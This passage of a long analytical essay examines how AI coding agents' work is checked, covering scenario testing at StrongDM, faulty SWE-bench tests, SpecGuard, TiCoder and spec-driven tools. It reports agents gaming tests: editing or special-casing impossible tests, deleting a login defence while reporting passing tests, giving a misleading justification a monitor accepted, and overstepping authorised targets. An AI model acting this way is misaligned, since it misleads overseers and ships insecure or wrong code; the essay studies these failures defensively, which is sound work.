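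It is less clear who writes the scenarios. StrongDM says on its blog that humans define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints on it. But a picture in McCarthy's post shows an interface for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that a model drafts some of them and people choose among them. Outside accounts don't settle the question. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes people curating the scenarios but later states that no human wrote the test that validated the code. Most likely, people decide what the software is for and approve the scenarios, while models do much of the drafting and all of the routine judging.

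### How well the scenarios are held out

StrongDM's scenarios are less hidden than SpecBench's held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues used theirs only to evaluate programs, and no result went back to the agent. At StrongDM, the agents keep working until the scenarios pass. If an agent learns anything about why a scenario failed, it can adjust the code to that scenario, and after enough rounds it may have fitted the code to all of them without reading any. The scenarios would then serve the same purpose as SpecBench's visible tests, although they are harder to cheat because they exercise the whole product. A team could guard against this by setting some scenarios aside and running them only before a release.

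The judge is another weak point. Stanford Law School objects that when models both write the code and decide whether it works, they may share blind spots, and the evidence on correlated errors in the previous section supports that worry. However, a scenario that people approved gives the judge a statement of what the user wanted, which the agents reviewing unexplained functions didn't have. A model can compare a result with a clear statement quite well, but it will do worse where the scenario leaves a detail open and it has to rely on its own assumptions.

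StrongDM's product connects to services such as Slack and Okta, which manages employees' logins. Running thousands of tests an hour would breach those services' usage limits, so the team had agents build working copies of six services, which it calls digital twins, and runs the scenarios against those. A twin carries the same risk as a mock, but StrongDM had a sensible check. According to Taylor, whom Willison quotes, the team required the twins to work with popular, publicly available software that people had written to communicate with the real services. If an agent misunderstood Okta, its twin would probably fail to work with some of that software.

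Chauhan insists in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), on his site navan.dev, that the agent which writes the code must not be able to reach whatever validates that code. He lists ways the method still fails: the validator checks the wrong thing, the agent learns to satisfy the test system and not the user, or a twin drifts away from the real service. He prefers to let routine work through automatically and have risky work wait for a person, which is less strict than McCarthy's rules. He wants agents to be free to conclude that no change is needed, because an agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist will often invent one.

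McCarthy reports no defect counts, and there is little independent evidence of how often the software is wrong. The team published some of the factory's output, including CXDB, a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversations. An anonymous reader in Hacker News' *Building Attractor* discussion spent a few minutes with the code and listed several likely faults, such as errors that the program silently ignores. Someone who appeared to be from the team thanked the reader and promised to have agents work on them. A stranger's brief review is weak evidence, but scenarios miss ignored errors unless one of them happens to trigger the error.

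Chauhan writes that engineers who work this way are still responsible for what they ship. At StrongDM, that responsibility has already passed to other people. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, announced in March that the security company Delinea had bought StrongDM. Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026) reports that Taylor and Chauhan have left to found a company that helps others build software factories, and the conference site Sched lists McCarthy as head of a new firm in the same business. All three therefore have a commercial interest in the method's reputation. Whoever now maintains the code they left can't ask them what it was meant to do, and will have to work that out from the specifications and scenarios.

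## The tests themselves are wrong

Held-out tests catch an agent that has fitted its code to the visible tests, but only if the held-out tests are right. People get tests wrong too, and some of the most detailed evidence of how often comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that researchers released in 2023 and AI companies soon adopted to compare coding models.

Each SWE-bench problem starts with an issue report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs the tests that came with the project's real fix, along with older tests that should still pass. OpenAI found that some of these tests were unfair. In 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

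By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tests were limiting progress. The company took the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

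In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the code that the request didn't specify. In 18.8%, they checked for features nobody had asked for, and another 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI's summary attributes all 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but the body of the post also counts faults in the problem descriptions.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model kept failing, and unfair tests are one cause of failure, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16%. Some of them probably aren't, because an audit of failures would miss tests that let bad code pass. OpenAI also sells models that the benchmark ranks, so it gains if people blame the tests for a stalled score, but it published examples that anyone can check.

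### A correct solution that the tests reject

One of the faulty problems concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. Programmers can attach a type hint to a value, such as `a: str` for text, and a user complained that pyreverse ignored these hints. The user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`. An agent might add a function along these lines:

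```python
# In pylint/pyreverse/utils.py
def read_type_hint(node):
    ...  # find the hint and return its name for the diagram
```

Suppose the function works and the diagram comes out as the user wanted. The project's test file contains this line:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The project's developers named their function `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the request. The agent's code has no function with that name, so the test file's import fails and none of its tests run. Renaming the agent's function would fix the import error without changing any diagrams.

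The developers wrote this test to check their own code, which contained `get_annotation`, and it suited that purpose. The benchmark's builders later made the mistake of using it to judge all fixes, for which it is too strict, and the reviewers in 2024 let it through.

An over-strict test can also favor a model that remembers the answer. In a problem from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the request doesn't explicitly mention. While solving it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, so passing one of them may show only that the model saw the answer in training.

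### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests, and models' attempts at them. Codex agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

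The two reviews weren't fully independent. Both started from the same 286 tasks, and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the estimate may be low.

Unlike the earlier audit, this one looked for weak tests as well as over-strict ones. Engineers chose low coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review agents chose it in 4.1%. The agents may therefore be worse at noticing missing checks than overly strict ones.

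In a comment on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts are similar, at 23% to 25% of the benchmark, if we exclude the low-coverage tasks because a model can pass those.

Low coverage partly explains how models could pass 80.3% of a benchmark in which only about 70% of the tasks were sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' saved history. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason.

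### When a test contradicts the request

In these benchmarks the agent never sees the tests, so a faulty test only lowers its score. In real software projects, an agent can usually read the tests and often edit them. If a test contradicts the request, the agent should stop and tell someone.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents do something else. The researchers took problems from SWE-bench Verified and had a language model alter the tests so that no correct solution could pass. In the "one-off" version, the model changed a single expected value, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added another that contradicted it. The researchers then ran both the developers' real fix and the unfixed code against the altered tests, and discarded any task that either one passed. That left 349 tasks in each version.

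The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions were to follow the written request, leave the tests alone and, if a test was flawed, stop and explain why. Zhong and colleagues therefore counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off versions of 103 short programming puzzles. Some agents changed the tests despite the instruction, while others wrote code that produced whatever answer each test required.

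Those models are now old, but what the experiment showed about working conditions may outlast its rates:

- Wording mattered a great deal on the short puzzles. When the instructions told GPT-5 to follow the specification and pass all the tests, it cheated on 92% of the conflicting versions. When they told it to stop at a flawed test, the rate fell to 1%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only lowered it from 66% to 54%.
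- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only kept performance up and stopped agents from editing them, though not from writing code that catered to them.
- Giving agents a way out helped some models. In the main experiment, the surrounding software returned each failed attempt with its test results and had the agent continue, which made the instruction to stop rather hollow. When agents could end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

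A good part of GPT-5's 54% therefore came from a set-up that gave it no way to hand the problem back. Many real set-ups have the same flaw, including any that tells an agent to keep going until the tests pass.

### A login defence that disappeared

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) applies the same method to newer models and gives an example of the harm such a pass can do. A website recognises a logged-in visitor by a session identifier that the visitor's browser sends with every request. In a session fixation attack, an attacker gets somebody to log in under an identifier the attacker knows, and can then use that person's account. Websites prevent this by issuing a new identifier at the right moment.

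The written request required the agent to keep this defence, but the researchers' altered test conflicted with it. The agent deleted the line of code that issued the new identifier and reported that all the tests passed. The report was accurate, but a manager who read only the report would have approved a less secure login.

### Newer rates

| Model | Tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | SWE-bench, one expected value altered | 76% |
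| GPT-5 (2025) | SWE-bench, contradictory test added | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Anthropic's impossible coding problems | 45.0%, or 37.5% with a warning |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic's impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% with a warning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | SWE-bench, as reported in *SpecGuard* | 81% |

The Anthropic numbers come from *Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of the company's April 2026 system card, a developer's own account of how it tested a model. The "warning" is an added instruction against reward hacking. Biyani and Dvijotham give the 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only in their opening figure, without explaining how they measured it.

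These rates can't rank the models, because the tasks, instructions and ways out all differ, and GPT-5's results show how much those matter. However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, separately found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other publicly available model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, behaves better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This test measures whether a model stays within its permissions, not how it handles a bad test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with both models, and an automated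 monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's and 19.5% of Sol's. Reward hacking was among the types of misbehaviour that were less common with Astra.

However, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of those tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In a separate hacking exercise, Astra often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. Experiments like *ImpossibleBench* depend on the agent taking the task at face value, so a low rate from a suspicious model is weaker evidence of how it will treat a genuine mistake in a company's tests.

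### Proving a conflict before the agent starts

Biyani and Dvijotham try to find the contradiction before an agent can exploit it. Their system, SpecGuard, uses a language model in three separate roles, along with Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

1. One agent reads the request and explores the code with the tests removed. It writes a small program in Lean that behaves as the request says the software should. It can't see the tests because a bad test might mislead it.
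2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean. Its instructions are to copy what each test demands without judging or repairing it.
3. A third agent connects the two translations. For each test, it works out which input to give the Lean program and compares the output with the expected value. If it can't make an honest connection, it has to leave that test undecided.
4. Lean's proof checker confirms that the system has covered every translated test and that the Lean program fails at least one.

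One request says that Django should print years with four digits, adding zeros at the front where necessary. The altered test expects the year 1 to appear as `001`. In simplified form, the two translations are:

```lean
-- From the request
def run (year : Nat) : String := padLeft (toString year) 4

-- From the altered test, for year 1
def demand : String := "001"
```

The program gives `0001` for the year 1, and the test demands `001`. Any other program that follows the request must also give `0001`, so it must also fail. In logical notation, Lean has established

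¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

which means that no program f satisfies both the translated request and the translated test. The proof is easy, since Lean only has to run a calculation and compare two values. The hard part is producing translations that belong together. Among 99 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined, 69% came from the step that connects the two translations, and none came from the proof checker.

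Biyani and Dvijotham call the proof a certificate, and anyone can rerun it without trusting the models that wrote it. But Lean doesn't check whether the translations are faithful to the original English and Python. One of the researchers' own examples reached the right verdict, but its proof doesn't support that verdict. The connecting code always reports a failure, so the certificate would hold whatever the test required.

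### How well it works

The researchers ran SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks with altered tests. It detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts and certified up to 51.1%, but those figures belong to different models. Claude Fable 5 detected the most, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the most certificates. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the tasks directly, by reading the request, code and tests and taking a majority vote of five opinions. With the same model in both systems, the comparison is less flattering to SpecGuard than the best figures suggest:

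| GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflicts certified | 51.1% | none |
| Conflicts declared harmless | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard detected slightly fewer conflicts than the judge and raised more false alarms. Its advantage is that it left about a third of the conflicts undecided, while the judge always gave a verdict and marked two in five of the broken tasks as sound. SpecGuard cost $0.26 a task, compared with $0.84 for the judge.

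False alarms would matter more in practice than they did in the experiment, because most real tasks have no conflict. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks and 50 contain a conflict. At the rates in the table, SpecGuard would detect about 28 of the 50 and raise 57 false alarms, so two out of three of its alarms would be false. The judge would detect 30 and raise about 22 false alarms. But a few of the alarms counted as false in the experiment may have been justified, since the unaltered tasks came from SWE-bench, which already has many faulty tests.

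Biyani and Dvijotham also report an audit of 60 certificates, 15 from each of four models, all for conflicts that SpecGuard had identified correctly. The audit found 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from the open model Kimi K3. The sample left out false alarms, so it can't show how often the models write certificates against sound tests.

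The most realistic trial used 22 conflicts that arose naturally in GitHub projects in 2026. The researchers searched for phrases such as "wrong assertion" and "incorrect test", then checked each case by hand. SpecGuard identified nine of the 22, wrongly cleared one and left twelve undecided. Eight of the nine came with a certificate, although the paper's opening figure shows all nine as certified. The result is useful for a first attempt, but a team relying on SpecGuard would still have missed more than half of the conflicts.

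SpecGuard also can't help with the most common fault OpenAI found in its first audit, which was over-strict tests. SpecGuard looks for tests that no correct program can pass. The pyreverse test rejects many good solutions, but a program that happens to use the name `get_annotation` can satisfy both the request and the test, so there is no contradiction to prove.

### Which document governs

Biyani and Dvijotham assume that the written request is right and that the tests and existing code may be wrong. This makes sense for one danger they consider, an outsider who slips a bad test into a shared project. It also suits ordinary bug fixes, where an old test may have recorded the bug as correct behaviour.

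But the certificate doesn't depend on that assumption. It shows that two statements can't both hold, and it would look the same if the request were wrong. OpenAI lists misleading prompts among the faults in SWE-bench Pro, meaning prompts that point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The 22 natural conflicts can't show how common misleading prompts are, because the researchers found those conflicts by searching for complaints about tests.

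In old software, the written requirements are often the part that is out of date. Suppose the shop's written policy says that a manager must approve refunds over $100. Last year, after a run of fraud, the owner lowered the limit to $50, and an engineer updated the code and tests but forgot the policy. Now someone asks an agent to make the software match the policy. SpecGuard could correctly certify a conflict, because the policy allows a $60 refund without approval and the test doesn't. An agent that always followed the request over the tests would then restore the $100 limit and undo the owner's protection against fraud.

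If instead the engineer had typed 50 by mistake, the policy, test and certificate would be the same, but the agent would be right to change the test. The right action depends on what the owner decided last year. The project's history might help, if the engineer recorded why the test changed. A later date on the test is weak evidence by itself, because people also edit tests just to make a failure go away. Mughal and Bilal ask what one would cite to defend an expected value, and the same question applies to a sentence in a policy.

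An agent's explanation is not much better as evidence. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, the agent was asked to replace two outdated option names in Django's database code, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and cited backward compatibility as the reason. Another Claude model, monitoring for cheating, accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues knew it was wrong because they had arranged for the test to be altered. But many projects keep old behaviour so that existing users' programs continue to work, and a reviewer who didn't know where the test came from might reasonably have accepted the explanation too.

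In 51 of SpecGuard's 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the request didn't cover. One request was about stacking matrices, while the altered test expected 8 for an entry in a matrix product that should be 6. An agent that makes the software return 8 breaks it without disobeying the request. Arithmetic determines the correct entry regardless of the request or the test, but no such rule exists for a refund limit.

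Someone with authority over the software therefore has to settle these conflicts, and the agent should stop and ask them. This takes people's time. If a team using GPT-5.6 Sol held back every task that SpecGuard flagged or left undecided, it would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. The agent also needs to ask in terms the person understands. A shop owner can't use a Lean certificate, but can easily say whether a $60 refund needs a manager.

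## An agent proposes tests and the user approves them

Microsoft Research built TiCoder, a tool that helps people get the function they want from a language model by asking them about specific examples. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, describe how it works. The user writes a short description of a function, and TiCoder then follows these steps:

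1. It has a language model write many candidate programs (100 in the experiments) and many candidate tests (50), each of which pairs an input with an expected output.
2. It runs the tests on the programs and picks the test that splits them most evenly into passes and failures.
3. It shows the user that test and asks whether the expected output is right.
4. After a "yes", it discards the programs that fail the test. After a "no", it discards the programs that pass. The user can also answer "undefined" if the question has no proper answer, such as one about the square root of −4 in a program that handles only positive numbers. That answer discards nothing.
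5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on the remaining programs up to a set number of questions, then returns the survivors along with the tests that the user approved.

To choose a test, TiCoder counts the programs that pass it and the programs that fail it:

score = smaller count ÷ larger count

An even split scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0.

### Two questions about shared elements

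Lahiri gives an example in which the user asks for a function that finds "the shared elements from two lists". The questions and answers below are his, but the counts are illustrative. Suppose the model writes 12 programs. Five compare the lists position by position and keep a number only if both lists have it in the same place. Three keep repeated numbers, and four list each shared number once. TiCoder asks whether this is right:

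```python
common([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]) == [2, 3]
```

The user says "yes". The five programs that compare positions return an empty list here, so TiCoder discards them. It then asks about a list with repeats:

```python
common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2, 2]
```

The user says "no", because 2 should appear only once, and TiCoder discards the three programs that keep repeats.

| | Compare positions | Keep repeats | List each number once | Total left |
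|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| After "yes" to `[2, 3]` | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| After "no" to `[2, 2]` | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At the start, the test with repeats would have scored 3 ÷ 9 and the other test 5 ÷ 7, so TiCoder uses the other test first. The test with repeats then splits the remaining programs three to four.

If the last four programs return the numbers in different orders, TiCoder can propose a test of the order too. But a user who doesn't care about the order has no good answer. Answering "yes" would discard acceptable programs and save a test that is too strict. "Undefined" is safer, although TiCoder's designers meant it for a different situation.

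The model turns its guesses about what the user wants into tests, and the user approves or rejects them, deciding what the code should do one example at a time. The approved tests stay with the code and can catch later mistakes. The design doesn't specify who may edit the tests afterwards, and presumably whoever accepts the code is responsible for it.

### What the user study measured

In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. The study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers.

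Each participant did three short Python tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list. For each task, the researchers had prepared one correct program and four faulty ones. The faulty ones were written by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was cheap and fairly weak even then. Participants had to say which program, if any, was correct, and could run the code to check.

Participants used a different assistant for each task. One showed all five programs. Another showed two tests, asked whether each should pass, and discarded programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed only the test inputs and asked the participant to supply the outputs.

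| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | User supplies outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported cognitive load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as were both reductions in cognitive load. The improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not.

Some of the gain came from having fewer programs to check, since correct answers left three or four of the five. But that would only raise the odds of guessing correctly from 20% to 25–33%. The tests probably also helped people understand the task. In one task, participants without tests struggled to ask the interviewer what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they made up an example, while those with tests could point to one.

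However, the set-up favoured TiCoder. The researchers had checked that each test would expose one or two faulty programs. They also told participants what the function should do and answered questions about it. The study therefore shows that people can recognise behaviour somebody has described to them, which is easier than working out for themselves what they want.

Even so, some participants answered wrongly. For example, the smallest number missing from [1,2,4,6], counting from 0, is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the expected output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output said 3. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that people might also have approved a test that expected 3. However, in a task where the proposed tests were wrong, everyone answering yes-or-no questions rejected them.

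The researchers also ran TiCoder on two sets of short Python problems with a simulated user, who answered without error by consulting the correct program. On one set, MBPP, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 70% to 81% after one yes-or-no question and 83% after five. An older, weaker model, code-davinci-002, gained more, rising from 48% to 68% and then 82%. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points, but the gains in its table, for seven models on both sets, average about 33 points even for the version that gained most. All seven models are now out of date, but Lahiri still relied on this study in 2026 for evidence of how people use TiCoder.

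### Getting the most from each answer

Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, because nobody else knows what the user has in mind. Since users have limited time to answer questions, he wants each question to yield as many correct specifications as possible.

Information theory gives a way to measure this. If all the remaining programs are equally likely to be right and a share p of them passes a test, the answer is worth

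−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A test that half the programs pass provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give, so seven such answers could single out one program in 128. A test that every program passes provides no information. TiCoder's score ranks tests in the same order as this formula if no program crashes.

But the programs might divide evenly over something unimportant, such as the order of a list, while only one in 20 handles refunds safely. Lahiri would like to rank questions by how many bugs the answers would prevent, but he lists this as an unsolved problem. Another is the expense of generating many versions of a large program just to find where they differ.

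The problem is more serious when all the candidates share a misreading. Suppose every program for the refund rule applies the $100 limit to each refund separately, and the programs differ only over a refund of exactly $100. TiCoder will show the owner a test of that case. The test with two $60 refunds on one order scores 0 because all the programs agree on it, so TiCoder would show it only if it ran out of higher-scoring tests. The owner would probably approve a few sensible tests and still receive the wrong program, and might trust it more for having approved them.

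If the owner saw that test and rejected the expected result, TiCoder would discard every program. The owner would at least learn that none of them was right, but TiCoder can't choose a program that the model hasn't written. In the simulations by Fakhoury and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo wrote no correct program in 100 attempts for 13% of the MBPP problems. Some of those failures may reflect the model's lack of skill, but the user's answers couldn't have fixed any of them.

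Using several models to write the programs might help a little, although different models often make the same mistakes. It would be better to reserve a few questions for cases where an error would be expensive, even if all the programs agree. Most of the answers would be predictable, but the shop owner would see the second $60 refund.

### Whose answer counts

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, agree with Lahiri that software needs human judgement, but they doubt that people can supply it all in advance. They note that people often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state a general rule. This is a good argument for TiCoder, which has users judge particular behaviours.

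They also point out that people discover what they want by using software. In their example, someone realises only after an agent has processed a four-figure refund that refunds need human approval. A week earlier, that person might have approved a test that allowed the refund. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) builds its tasks around this pattern, in which users try the software and return with new requirements and complaints.

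People can also disagree with each other. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a request to "prioritize VIP traffic", which a company's networking and billing teams might understand differently. TiCoder has no way to record that two people want different things, so if one team answered "yes" to a test and the other answered "no", it would discard every program.

The person who answers the agent's questions is often not the person the software affects. Krentsel and colleagues allow product managers, domain experts and compliance reviewers to stand in for users, and expect them to consult those users. TiCoder asks whoever is using it. A developer can decide whether a list should contain repeats, but has no special knowledge of a shop's refund policy. The customers and cashiers affected by that policy never see the questions.

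A team therefore has to decide whose answer counts before it can make good use of the questions.

### Asking or working it out

An agent shouldn't ask about everything, because many answers are already in a project's files. Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, report on two roundtables of researchers and practitioners. They expect agents to infer tests and formal specifications from documentation, code and issue reports, while developers judge whether the results capture what users want. They also expect human programmers to remain liable for the code and tests that agents write. As in Lahiri's view, a person still has the final say, but the agent does more of the work before asking anyone.

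TiCoder's own early results offer some support for inferring correctness instead of asking the user. Lahiri and colleagues compared it with CodeT, which has a model write both programs and tests, then ranks the programs by the tests they pass, without asking anyone. On the HumanEval problems, CodeT's top choice was right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for TiCoder after one question. TiCoder moved ahead after a second question. On MBPP, TiCoder was ahead after one question, by 71% to 64%.

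Those problems were short and mostly conventional. Paying customers leave out much more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by a language model that had the full requirements. After that it had to build the software without further help. For two models, the researchers also tried giving no answers and giving all the requirements at the start:

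| Tasks passed | No questions | After questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking clearly helped, but the 6% and 5% may make guessing look worse than it is. The tests require the software to start in a particular way and to use particular input and output formats, and the agents had instructions to ask about these. An agent that guessed a different format would fail even if a real client would have been happy with it, much as a good fix for pyreverse could fail because of a function's name. But the models learned more than formats, since they also improved by 30 and 38 percentage points on separate questions about what the client wanted.

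Agents sometimes wrote faulty software even after getting good answers to their questions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, failed 33 of the 100 tasks after asking its questions. Some agents also misunderstood requirements that the client had fully explained.

### Whether agents ask without being told to

The agents in *SWE-Clar* had instructions to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise for themselves when they need to ask. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, took 300 programming and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated person questions.

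On the programming tasks, four leading models of early 2026 succeeded 67% to 85% of the time when they had all the information, counting a task as a success if any of three attempts passed. When they had to decide what to ask, they succeeded 1% to 9% of the time and resolved only 24% to 36% of the gaps in the information. Two OpenAI models mostly continued with wrong assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

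The drop is so steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If it has a 36% chance of resolving each of four gaps, and the chances are independent, it will resolve all four in fewer than 2% of attempts. These results show that agents can fail to resolve gaps even when they have a way to ask about them. The figures don't measure how often agents fail on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose gaps that agents couldn't fill by searching or guessing.

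Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding useful questions and penalizing irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. In the earlier *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), interaction improved agents' performance by up to 74% when bug reports were missing details. The person also has to be able to answer, which *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines separately from how much the answer would help. All these studies used simulated people, though, and a real customer may not know the answer or may give a wrong one.

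Agents can't find every gap at the start. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. People also leave some requirements until later. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, about 31% of the requirements missing from the opening request came up after the first quarter of the exchange. An agent therefore needs a way to ask questions while it works, and somebody has to be available to answer.

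## An agent drafts the requirements and a person signs them off

TiCoder asks its user about one example at a time. In spec-driven development, an agent instead drafts what it judges to be the software's full requirements, and a person approves that document before the agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the usual order: the specification becomes the source of truth, and an agent generates code from it or checks code against it.

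Software engineers have tried for about fifty years to write specifications before code, but the documents took a lot of work to write and soon went out of date. An agent can draft one in minutes. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects, and developers first saved 92% of those files in 2026. Two of the most popular tools are Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, and GitHub's Spec Kit, which works with about 34 different agents.

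### From a prompt to a finished feature

Suppose the shop owner types "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval" into Kiro. As Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* explains, the agent expands the prompt into a file of user stories, acceptance criteria and edge cases. It writes them in EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a format that pairs a condition with a response:

```text
WHEN a cashier requests a refund over $100
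THE SYSTEM SHALL require a manager's approval
```

The owner can edit the file or add missing cases. According to Kiro's current documentation, the owner can also comment on specific passages and send all the comments to the agent at once. When the owner confirms the requirements, the agent moves on to the design.

Spec Kit has similar stages. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) lists them as Specify, Plan, Tasks and Implement. Spec Kit also has two optional commands. One asks the user up to five multiple-choice questions about unclear requirements, according to Panaversity's *Analyze & Clarify*. The other compares the finished documents with each other before coding starts. According to a guide by Bitovi, this second command reports gaps but changes nothing until the user asks.

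| Stage | Kiro | Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The person comments, edits and confirms | The person edits, and can ask for clarifying questions |
| Design | The person reviews the architecture, data models and testing strategy | The person reviews the plan |
| Tasks | The person adjusts priorities and marks some tasks as optional | The person can have the documents compared |
| Code | The agent does the tasks one at a time or all together | The agent does the tasks |
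| Tests | The person can run tests that the agent derived from the requirements | The person can ask for a check of the code against the specification |

A shop owner can judge the requirements but probably not the data models, so their control over the result mostly ends with the first document. If the owner changes the requirements later, Kiro can update the design and tasks to match. Kiro can also scan the code and tick off the tasks it considers finished, in which case the progress list shows the agent's assessment of its own work.

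Approval can also be minimal or absent. In Spec Kit, the user approves a document by running the next command. Kiro's Quick Spec option generates all three documents in one pass without stopping for approval, so a Kiro specification may have no human approval.

### From a sentence to a counterexample

Kiro can turn some requirements into property-based tests, which check a rule on many random inputs instead of a few chosen ones. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* uses the example of a traffic-light simulator that must never show green in two directions at once. The agent restates this requirement as a rule about any sequence of operations, then writes a test that runs random sequences and counts the green lights.

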